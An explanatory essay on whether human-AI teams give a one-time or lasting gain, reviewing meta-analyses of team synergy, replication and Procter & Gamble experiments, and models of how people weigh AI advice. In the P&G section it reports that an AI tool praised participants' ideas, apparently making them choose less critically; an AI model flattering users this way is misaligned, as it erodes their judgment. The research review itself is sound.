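# Do human-AI teams give a one-time gain or a lasting acceleration?

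## What is the difference between a step and a sustained acceleration?

A human-AI team is a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system working on the same task, such as a radiologist reading a scan with a program's diagnosis on the screen, or an engineer directing a coding agent. The best-known teams come from chess. In 1998 the champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players consult a chess program during the game. For some years a person with a program could beat the program alone, but that advantage faded as the programs improved. People called these teams centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, and now use the name for any team in which a person directs an AI.

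We can't tell from chess what will happen in medicine, software or science. Human-AI teams might bring a single gain that disappears once the AI is good enough on its own, or they might keep speeding up progress. Forecasts of how fast AI will advance, and plans that rely on people to check what AI does, depend on which is right.

### Person alone, AI alone, team

Judging a team takes three measurements on the same task: the score of the person working alone, the score of the AI working alone, and the score of the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two ways in which the team can come out ahead. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy means that it does better than the better of its two members. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write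 the two as differences in performance, P:

- augmentation = P(team) − P(person)
- synergy = P(team) − the larger of P(person) and P(AI)

Synergy can therefore never exceed augmentation. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) splits synergy into two halves. The AI has to improve on the person, and the person has to improve on the AI. The second, less familiar half is called "AI augmentation."

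Some invented scores show the difference between a step and a sustained acceleration. One person, who gets 70 out of 100 cases right, works with four successive versions of an AI.

| AI version | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 60 | 76 | +6 | +6 |
| Second | 70 | 72 | 82 | +12 | +10 |
| Third | 70 | 88 | 88 | +18 | 0 |
| Fourth | 70 | 96 | 92 | +22 | −4 |

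Augmentation grows with every version, but by the fourth the team gets four fewer answers right than the AI would alone. Someone who compared the team only with the person would miss this and conclude that teamwork kept improving. Real experiments have also found teams that do better than the person but worse than the AI. In one that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 69%. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis, finds a similar pattern on average across many experiments, with augmentation at 0.53 standard deviations and synergy at −0.35.

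Augmentation without synergy can still be worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety sometimes rule out leaving a decision to the AI, in which case the right comparison is with the person alone. Otherwise, a team without synergy is no better a choice than its stronger member alone.

### Two meanings of complementarity

Synergy requires that the person and the AI know different things or fail on different cases, so that each can catch some of the other's errors. In the strict sense, complementarity is this condition, but researchers also use the word for two outcomes that are easy to confuse.

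When people who study human-AI teams report a gain, they often mean that the team scored higher on one task. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines this formally as complementarity. A team shows complementarity if, on a set of cases with known answers, its error is lower than both the person's and the AI's. This is the same as synergy, and it is a yes-or-no property of one task, one set of cases and one way of working together.

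When economists call AI and labour complements, they mean that human work remains a valuable input to a larger process, and sometimes an essential one. Their usual test is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms swap AI for labour when relative prices change, not how well anyone performs a task. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing economies, calls AI and labour "gross substitutes" when the elasticity is above one and "gross complements" when it is below one, in which case cheaper AI raises the demand for labour.

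Suppose a laboratory uses AI to design drugs and technicians to test them. The AI becomes so good that a chemist who edits its designs makes them worse on average, so there is no longer synergy in design. But every design still needs a test that only the technicians can run, so an AI that produces ten times as many designs makes an hour of a technician's time worth more. Human work is still a complement to AI in the economists' sense, even though no human-AI team there outperforms the AI alone at the AI's own tasks. There can also be synergy where human work isn't essential. An editor may slightly improve a machine translation that the publisher could have printed without her.

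A hospital may need doctors even if they don't improve the AI's diagnoses, so an experiment in which AI alone out-diagnoses a doctor with AI does not show that the hospital can do without them. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) doubts that differences in ability will keep people involved in the long run, because one system may reproduce the other's useful abilities or do better by different means. It gives two other reasons for human participation that do not depend on ability.

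People can also be indispensable without making progress faster. If only people can do part of a job, and they can't do it any faster, that part is a bottleneck. Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks matter. In the literature that *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys, Jones and Tonetti find that human labour holds growth back because it improves slowly, while Davidson and colleagues find that runaway growth is still possible if automation spreads fast enough.

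### Three curves

A step raises performance or output once, after which growth returns to its former rate or the gain disappears. A sustained acceleration keeps the rate of progress above what it would otherwise have been, or keeps raising that rate.

Economists make a similar distinction between inventions. *Generative AI at the crossroads* uses the light bulb as an example of a step. Productivity grew faster while bulbs were spreading, and once the market was full, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, contrasts such inventions with general purpose technologies, like the electric dynamo, and with inventions in the method of invention, like the microscope. Both of these can keep contributing to growth because they lead to further inventions.

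The difference between a step and a sustained acceleration is small at first but grows over time. If two economies start at the same size, and one gets a single 10% boost and grows at 2% a year while the other gets no boost but grows at 3%, the second overtakes the first within ten years and is almost 50% larger after fifty. This is why the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) treats the growth rate of productivity as more important than its level in the long run.

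For human-AI teams, the quantity to plot is the team's gain over AI alone each year. Three simple curves describe most of the patterns people have in mind.

The gain may shrink to nothing. For example, a team might produce 10% more than the AI alone this year, 5% more next year, and no more the year after. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a version of this decline. When the person's and the AI's information overlaps only mildly, the team does best while the AI is weak, but past a certain level of AI ability, the AI does best alone. The model assumes that the person stays the same while the AI improves.

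If the team's lead over the AI alone stays at 10% year after year, the gain is still a step, because both grow at the same rate. If the AI's output doubles every year, that lead means the team reaches any given level about seven weeks before the AI would alone.

The gain may instead compound, reaching 10% in the first year, 21% in the second and 33% in the third, until after ten years the team produces 2.6 times as much as the AI alone. This requires feedback, meaning that something the team produces this year, such as better tools or better-trained people, has to speed up next year's work by more than the AI could have alone.

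The effect of a constant gain also depends on what the team produces. If AI lets a factory make 10% more shoes each year than it otherwise would, that is a step. The same gain in a research team's discoveries raises the rate of progress for as long as it lasts, provided that discoveries do not become harder to find at the same pace.

None of these curves shows how fast progress is going overall. If the team's gain over AI alone falls to zero, progress may well continue or speed up, but people will no longer be adding to it. A short period of human-AI teamwork could even have lasting effects if the teams use it to build better AI.

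### Who expects what

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks the team phase is real but short. In February 2026 he described software engineering as being in a "centaur phase", as Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* reported. An engineer with an AI agent may now be the strongest combination in the field, as a chess player with a computer once was, but the phase may be "very brief", which Axios paraphrased as "perhaps only a few years". At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, ITPro quoted him as saying that models might be "six to 12 months away" from doing most or all of what software engineers do. His colleague Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that engineers still matter, and reconciled the two views by saying that "Dario is talking about what's next". Both men have an interest in these claims because Anthropic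 sells the tools.

Kasparov is more hopeful about people. WGBH's *Garry Kasparov and the Game of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports his view that humans have always built machines and adapted to them. In *Fortune*, Kasparov (2017) wrote that people's task is to think up new directions for AI to explore, which he said a machine could never do. He has also drawn a general law from chess, that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He told *Communications of the ACM* that he was sure this holds in every field where people and machines cooperate. Even if it does, the law only compares teams with each other, so it could be true in a field where the machine alone beats both.

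Some researchers of human-AI collaboration have a more testable version of this idea. They argue that people can learn when to trust the AI, but that most experiments don't give them the chance. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' review. The typical study ran for one session with about 30 trials and no practice, and did not tell participants whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 standard deviations with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study assigned feedback at random, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues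 call the evidence tentative.

People can also improve enough that AI assistance no longer helps them. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters working unaided improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy between two waves, and by the later wave the best form of AI assistance no longer gave them a measurable benefit. Dividing the cases between raters and AI according to confidence still helped, reaching 90.3% accuracy, higher than either achieved alone.

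The human contribution may also move to different tasks. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once a chess engine is far stronger than its human partner, a person who interferes with its moves is more likely to spoil them than improve them. The same person may still add something by setting objectives, choosing tools or handling exceptions. They call the shifting line between useful and useless human input a "dynamic complementarity boundary". In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) likewise want people to move towards specifying, verifying and overseeing work, but concede that this shift barely shows in labour-market data so far. The idea is plausible but hard to refute, because whenever AI takes over a task, someone can name a higher-level one that people still do. It becomes a testable prediction only if its supporters name the higher-level task in advance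 and test the AI alone on that too.

The remaining answer is that progress can accelerate without people. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that AI may be only one to two years from the point where one generation "autonomously builds the next". On this view, progress speeds up when the team phase ends, because the AI no longer has to wait for people. Other constraints could still slow it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four leading AI firms to estimate how far research labour can substitute for computing power. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so the loop of AI building AI could run. But if progress depends on experiments at the largest scale, computing power may remain the limit.

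### What evidence would tell the answers apart

All three curves above start at the same 10% gain, so a single experiment at the start can't distinguish them. Ferrario and colleagues note that current measures don't show whether a team's advantage lasts as AI systems change and people learn. Finding out requires comparing the person, the AI and the team again with each new version of the AI. MIT Sloan, reporting on Vaccaro and colleagues' work, suggests randomised experiments for that comparison. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) adds that each arrangement has to build up its own learning history. Someone who has worked with AI for a year will have learned differently than they would have alone, so the "person alone" scores should come from people who worked alone throughout.

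If the team phase is short, synergy should fall to zero or below as the AI improves, even among practised people who get feedback, and it should not reappear elsewhere in the job. If learning keeps people valuable, practised teams should keep their lead through several versions of the AI, or lose it on the old task and show a measurable lead on a new one. A lead on a new task will be the hardest to establish. If the new task is deciding what is worth working on, there is no agreed way to score it, and often nobody has tried leaving the decision to the AI. Without an AI-alone score, a gain over the unaided person proves only augmentation, as Ciancarini and Pareschi observe.

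A single measurement of uplift, the factor by which AI help multiplies the speed or output of people's work, cannot distinguish a step from a sustained acceleration. An engineer who finishes ordinary software three times as fast with AI has shown augmentation, but if the factor is still three a year later, the gain is a step. A factor that keeps growing would suggest acceleration, as would a field that keeps producing results faster than its old trend after everyone in it has adopted the tools. Even then, it would be unclear whether the people or the AI were responsible. Testing that would require removing the people from part of the work and seeing whether the pace drops.

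## How often do human-AI teams beat the better partner?

Across more than a hundred experiments that measured the person, the AI and the team, teams on average did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two partners. Teams tended to beat both partners when the person was stronger than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was stronger.

### What the 2024 review counted

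Vaccaro and colleagues published their selection rules before they began, so that they could not pick studies to suit a result. A paper had to describe an original experiment in which a person and an AI did a task together. It also had to report scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two combined, with the number of participants and the spread of their scores. The team searched three databases for papers in English published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met the rules. These contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes, because many experiments tested several kinds of team or scored them in several ways.

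The tasks ranged from sorting images to writing code, so the scores were not directly comparable. The review puts them on one scale with Hedges' g, a measure of how far apart two averages are:

g ≈ (average score of the team − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 10 points on a test, a g of 0.5 means the team scored five points above the baseline. The full formula also shrinks the result slightly, because small samples exaggerate differences. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation and the better partner for synergy. Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores biases the comparison slightly against the team, because when the two partners are close, which one scores higher depends partly on luck.

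| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where the person was the stronger partner | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was the stronger partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

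The overall loss of 0.23 is small by the usual conventions, and it stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one experiment or paper is left out. There was no sign that journals had published results on synergy selectively. The gain of 0.64 over people alone is less certain because smaller studies reported larger gains. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true gain may be lower.

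Neither average reliably predicts how a particular team will do. Almost 98% of the variation in synergy is estimated to come from something other than sampling error. Some of these teams really were much better than their stronger member, and others were much worse.

### The stronger partner decides the sign

Most of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues tested explained little of this variation. AI explanations, displays of the AI's confidence, and the type of participant made no significant difference. The partners' relative ability made a very large difference, as the effects of 0.46 and −0.54 are a full standard deviation apart.

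The experiment with fake hotel reviews, which the same researchers also ran with photographs of birds, shows that a team's result can depend on how accurate the people are on their own. The interface was the same, the participants came from the same pool, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People alone got only 55% of the reviews right, and with the AI's help they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI's help, which was better than either partner alone.

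A team that only averaged its members' abilities could never beat both, so averaging can't explain the gains on tasks like the bird photographs. In more than 95% of the systems in the review, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

The same pattern makes augmentation, the team's gain over the person alone, a misleading guide to where teams work best. Teams beat the person alone by 0.74 standard deviations (0.63 to 0.85) where the AI was the stronger partner, and by less where the person was stronger. A company that measured its staff before and after they got the AI would therefore see the largest gains in jobs where the AI would have done better by itself.

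If the pattern across tasks also holds over time, synergy is a one-time gain that later reverses, because each improvement in AI would move some tasks from the group where teams beat the better partner to the group where they do worse. But the review compares separate experiments with different people and tasks, and doesn't follow one group of people through successive versions of an AI. People who had years to adjust might do better than the comparison implies.

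### Decisions and creation

The review also found that teams did worse than the better partner on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, but better on creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image.

The gain on creation tasks is the weaker finding. It is based on 34 of the 370 effect sizes, and its confidence interval includes zero, so there may be no real gain. The evidence that the two kinds of task differ is stronger (p = 0.006, meaning a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the two kinds did not differ).

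Vaccaro and colleagues think that creation tasks are easier to share. A good picture needs an idea, which the person may be better at, and a lot of routine filling in, which the AI can do. In most of the decision experiments, both partners answered the whole question and the person then picked an answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and they would like to see more. Those three gave an average synergy of 0.22 with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a substantial loss to a large gain.

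The difference between task types may partly reflect how good the AI was relative to the people. The analysis tested task type and relative ability separately, so it can't separate their effects. In the newer experiments that *AutoAnalysis* covers, AI alone did much better than people on decision tasks, but their performance was closer on creation tasks. If that was also true in the older experiments, teams may have done better at creation simply because the AI was not yet much better at it than the people.

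### What the averages leave out

Most of the systems in the review were classifiers and predictive models built for one narrow task, not generative AI, and its search for studies ended about seven months after ChatGPT came out. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about helping people supervise AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The clearest losses are therefore in the older studies, although an effect is also harder to detect in a smaller set of studies.

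The studies took place in conditions unlike most jobs. Julian Berger and his co-authors re-examined the 74 papers and found that all 370 effect sizes came from artificial settings, either laboratory or online studies, and that 332 came from studies with a single session. None of the participants were working with a tool they had used every day for a year. The review also had to leave out tasks that either the person or the AI could not do alone, which may be where a partnership helps most.

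Many of the experiments scored only accuracy. Counting cost and speed as well would often favour the AI, because a team that only equals the AI's accuracy still has to pay the person. Counting the severity of errors might favour the team. In the correspondence about the review, published as Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of an early draft objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear rare, disastrous mistakes, not because of average performance. The referee noted that in software even a 0.1% error rate can be crippling. The referee expected teams to beat the AI's average less and less often, but did not think this would end human-AI collaboration.

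Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended that researchers weight errors by how much harm they do. But experiments of this kind are too small to show whether people catch the disastrous mistakes. Some estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images, and an error that happens once in a thousand cases will almost never turn up among 15.

### Feedback and explanations

Berger and his co-authors believe the average is low because experiments rarely let people learn. The latest version of their reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), compares the 98 effect sizes obtained with feedback, which come from ten papers, with the 272 obtained without it.

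Feedback mattered mainly when the AI explained its answers. In those cases, average synergy was 0.30 with feedback (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11), so there is clear evidence of a loss without feedback but not of a gain with it. The estimated difference between the two averages is 0.60, with a 97% probability that it is above zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

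They think people can use explanations well only if they can check them. An explanation may make an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right, and someone who never learns the outcome can't find out how useful the explanations are. This might partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear overall effect of explanations.

None of the papers assigned feedback at random, so this correlation doesn't prove that feedback causes synergy. Researchers who give feedback might also pay for accuracy, run longer sessions, or pick an AI that is about as good as their participants, and any of these could raise synergy even if nobody learned anything. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, adding one feature from the original review each time, and the direction of the result never changed. It is therefore unlikely that any one of those features explains the whole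 correlation, but a feature that nobody recorded, or several features acting together, still could.

The evidence also comes from very few papers. Only four of the ten that Berger lists combined feedback with explanations, and those four supply just 24 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues, replying to their sceptical referee, had named five papers as examples of strong synergy, and four of those are also on Berger's list. This overlap fits the idea that feedback helps, but it also shows how much the evidence depends on a few research groups and the tasks they chose.

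Some direct evidence of learning comes from three experiments in which Berger and colleagues could follow people's choices from one case to the next. Participants gradually learned to side with the AI where it performed better, provided they had informative signals to go on. But learning to defer to a better AI only brings the team up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, people have to learn which of its answers are wrong, which is harder in a session of 30 cases.

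Nearly all of this concerns older systems. In a press release on the study, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (idw, 2026), the researchers say it is an open question how far the results apply to language models. They think chatbots could make it easier to give people personalised feedback.

### Generative AI has not changed the average

In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed up their earlier review with *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. AI agents did almost all of the new review, screening 15,495 records, reading the promising papers and extracting the numbers. The result was a set of 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

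The averages, 0.53 for augmentation (0.45 to 0.61) and −0.35 for synergy (−0.52 to −0.18), are similar to the old ones. The synergy average comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the inclusion rules this time did not require a score for the AI alone. Eight of the 54 were statistical outliers, and without them the synergy average is −0.20.

These results suggest that a far more capable and flexible kind of AI did not turn the average positive. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not establish that synergy declined as AI improved, because the two intervals mostly overlap, the tasks differ, and the intervening studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear loss.

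One feature associated with higher synergy was a division of labour, with the person and the AI handling different parts of the task (p = 0.031), as the authors had suspected in 2024 from three experiments. However, they tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two would probably have been significant by chance, and they treat the finding as a lead for future experiments. They also found again that AI helped people most where the AI was the stronger partner. They report this for augmentation and not for synergy, so the evidence that relative ability determines whether synergy is positive or negative still comes mainly from the older systems.

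The automated method seems to have worked reasonably well. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the sampled decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The authors did the human checks themselves, on equally small samples.

A more serious problem is that *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow compared with AI progress. Two large experiments published in journals in June 2026 took place in 2024.

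### Checking other people's research

In one rare case, AI made good researchers worse at part of their job. For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 groups. Each group had seven hours to check a published study in economics, political science or psychology. They had to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose up to two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up).

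Some groups worked without AI. Others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led groups, people were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves. They had to pass everything through ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

| | No AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
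| Major errors found per group | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per group | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Groups of researchers with ChatGPT did about as well as groups without it on most measures, but found fewer than half as many major errors. The differences in speed and minor errors could be due to chance. The groups with ChatGPT did not outperform humans alone (no augmentation), so they did not outperform the better partner (no synergy).

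The people were far stronger than the AI, so on the pattern from the 2024 review the team should have gained, but it didn't. This is partly because there was little room to improve at reproducing the results, since the organisers had already confirmed that the original code ran with small adjustments, and 94% of the groups without AI succeeded. But there was plenty of room to find more errors, and the AI seems to have hindered that. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people with an AI may have felt less responsible for the work. Nobody was paid for performance, and everyone became a co-author whatever they found.

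The AI-led groups are only a rough measure of AI alone. People still chose the prompts, moved the files and sometimes ran the code, which may have helped the AI in some cases and hindered it in others. In focus groups afterwards, participants described long debugging loops and growing frustration with writing prompts. The paper treats 37% as a lower bound. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which predate the agents that now finish long programming jobs on their own, so the ranking of the three arms might well be different today.

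In the focus groups, participants who had used ChatGPT as an assistant said that it sped up their work, but their measured times showed no such advantage.

### New products at Procter & Gamble

The second experiment found clear gains from AI but did not test AI alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) studied 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Each spent a day developing a solution to a real problem from their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges rated the solutions from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

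Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague to a person with AI barely raised the average. However, about 15% of solutions from pairs with AI ranked in the best tenth, compared with 6% from people alone without AI. The lead of pairs with AI over individuals with AI on this measure was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061).

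These gains are all augmentation. The experiment can't show synergy because the researchers never gave the same problems to the AI by itself. The omission matters because in a substantial share of the solutions, more than three quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the AI. Judges might have rated the AI's unaided answers just as highly, or found them generic if the value came from what the employees knew about their own products and put into their prompts.

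Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that human judgement retains its value in choosing between ideas. Participants came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, while people who had used AI did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may examine ideas less critically when an AI helped to produce them and praised them along the way. The AI users still ended up with better ideas, because all five of theirs were better to begin with. But no condition left the choice to the AI, so the study doesn't show whether either group chose better than the AI would have alone.

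## Why can a better AI make the team worse?

In the 2024 review, teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. This is largely because, as the AI gets better, a person's opinion can add less to it, and giving that opinion too much weight does more harm. The team may still improve with each new AI, but more slowly than the AI itself. Under some conditions, a team with a better AI even makes more mistakes than before.

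### Weighing two estimates

Suppose a person and an AI both estimate the price at which a house will sell, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The person's errors have a standard deviation of s_H (H for human) and the AI's errors have one of s_M (M for machine). The error correlation, r, is 0 if the two sets of errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the team gives the person's estimate a weight of w and the AI's the remaining 1 − w, the variance of the team's errors (their average squared size) is

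V(w) = w²·s_H² + (1 − w)²·s_M² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_H·s_M

At the best weight the slope of V is zero, which gives

w* = (s_M² − r·s_H·s_M) ÷ (s_H² + s_M² − 2r·s_H·s_M)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates. It is positive unless the estimates always differ by the same amount, so the sign of w* depends on the numerator. The person deserves a positive weight only if

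r < s_M ÷ s_H

If the AI's typical error is half the person's, combining the person's estimate with the AI's can improve on the AI's alone only if r, the correlation between their errors, is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the person's error is the AI's error plus unrelated noise, so the person's estimate adds nothing. Above 0.5, the best weight on the person's estimate is negative. Moving the AI's estimate away from the person's could then improve it slightly, but few people would treat their own opinion that way.

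If the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the person should always get some weight, but that weight shrinks quickly as the AI improves. In this table, the person's typical error stays at 10.

| AI's typical error | Variance, AI alone | Best weight on the person | Variance, best mix | Variance, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 25 | 20% | 20 | 31.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 25.25 |

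When the human and the AI are equally accurate, the best mix of their estimates halves the error variance. If the human's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 5, the best mix has a fifth less variance than the AI alone, but a plain average has more. If the AI's typical error falls to 1, the best mix reduces the AI's variance by only about 1%, and a plain average multiplies it by about 25.

The margin for error also shrinks. The team beats the AI only if the person's weight is below twice the best value, which means below 40% in the second row but below 2% in the third. In the third row, even someone who knows that the AI is better and gives their own view a weight of only 10% still does worse than the AI.

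The variance of the plain average falls with each row, from 50 to 25.25, but the AI's own variance falls a hundredfold over the same rows.

This calculation gives the person the same weight on every house. But if someone who is usually worse than the AI sees a crack in a house's foundations that isn't in the AI's data, they should overrule the AI on that house and defer to it on the rest.

### Counting the same evidence twice

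People don't usually calculate how much weight to give an AI's advice. They may treat it as an independent second opinion, even if it rests on the evidence they have already used. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of how much independence matters. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one, with no result from the other, has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, the second adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who then treats the AI's agreement as independent evidence will be far too confident. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans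 team up effectively*, describes a similar risk, that a radiologist will take an AI's agreement as proof of a wrong diagnosis.

The framework models this with a pool of equally informative clues. The person has seen some of them and the AI has seen some, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Ability is measured by precision, the inverse of error variance, so it grows in proportion to the number of clues. The person's ability is τ_H, the AI's is τ_A, and τ_0 stands for what everyone knows before seeing any clues. A person who treats the AI's clues as entirely new has an average squared error of

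1 ÷ T + 2λ·τ_A ÷ T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The first part is the error the person would have if the clues really were all new. The second is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the total with the error of the person alone, 1 ÷ (τ_0 + τ_H), and of the AI alone, 1 ÷ (τ_0 + τ_A), gives two thresholds of AI ability:

- Help starts to pay when τ_A exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ_0 + τ_H).
- The AI alone overtakes the team when τ_A exceeds [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] ÷ 4λ.

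Synergy exists only when the AI's ability is between the help threshold and the replacement threshold. Below that range the person does better without the AI, and above it the AI does better without the person. The next table gives both thresholds, as multiples of the person's ability, when τ_0 and τ_H are equal.

| Overlap | Help starts to pay at | Replacing the person pays at |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any ability | 2.56 |
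| 50% | any ability | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% or more | never the best choice | 1.00 |

As the partners' clues overlap more, the team beats either partner alone over a narrower range of AI capability. The AI adds fewer new clues, so it has to be more capable before they outweigh the harm from double-counting. The double-counting also distorts the team's answer more, so the AI overtakes the team at a lower level of capability. At 75% overlap and above, one partner alone always does at least as well as the team.

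In this model, a better AI can make the team worse in absolute terms. At 70% overlap, the average squared error is 0.500 for the person alone. The team's error rises to 0.514 as the AI's ability grows from nothing to a third of the person's, then falls, returning to 0.500 when the AI's ability reaches 0.8. Improving the AI therefore hurts the team only while the AI is much weaker than the person, so the model can't explain why teams do badly with very strong AI. For that, the paper cites Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that an update can make an AI more accurate but its team less accurate, because people start to rely on the AI too much.

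The replacement threshold exists only because people combine the evidence badly. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, so the researchers think training people to use AI could keep the team useful for longer. They also suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

Even perfect reasoning has a limit, though. If the AI improves by drawing more clues at random from a fixed pool, its overlap with the person stays about the same. A person who knows a quarter of the pool will know about 25% of the AI's clues, however many it has. Once the AI has four times as many clues as the person, it has the whole pool, including everything the person knows, so the best weight on the person is zero. This is the same limit as r = s_M ÷ s_H in the house-price example.

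This limit doesn't apply when people have clues that the AI can't access, such as how a patient looks and moves in the consulting room. In the model, a lasting advantage for the team depends on people having their own sources of information. A new sensor or a new kind of training data could remove that advantage.

### A test with two AI models

The February paper contains no experiment, but the same six researchers published a test in November. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first gave their own answer and a confidence level. They then saw an answer from an AI, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 cases from 315 workers.

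AI help raised the workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. With GPT-4o the team reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. With Llama the team scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The team with the stronger AI was therefore more accurate, but it was also the only one to score below its AI.

The February model predicts this pattern, but correlation neglect doesn't seem to be the cause. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so workers had little evidence to count twice. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data also rule out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but can't show how well they allowed for it.

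The workers' main mistake was trusting the AI too little: they gave its evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. The November model includes trust as a separate quantity. In it, a person who gives the AI's evidence less than half the proper weight will do worse than the AI alone once the AI is good enough, even if the person and the AI have no evidence in common. At the level of trust Kong and colleagues measured, this happens once the AI has about 2.3 times the person's ability.

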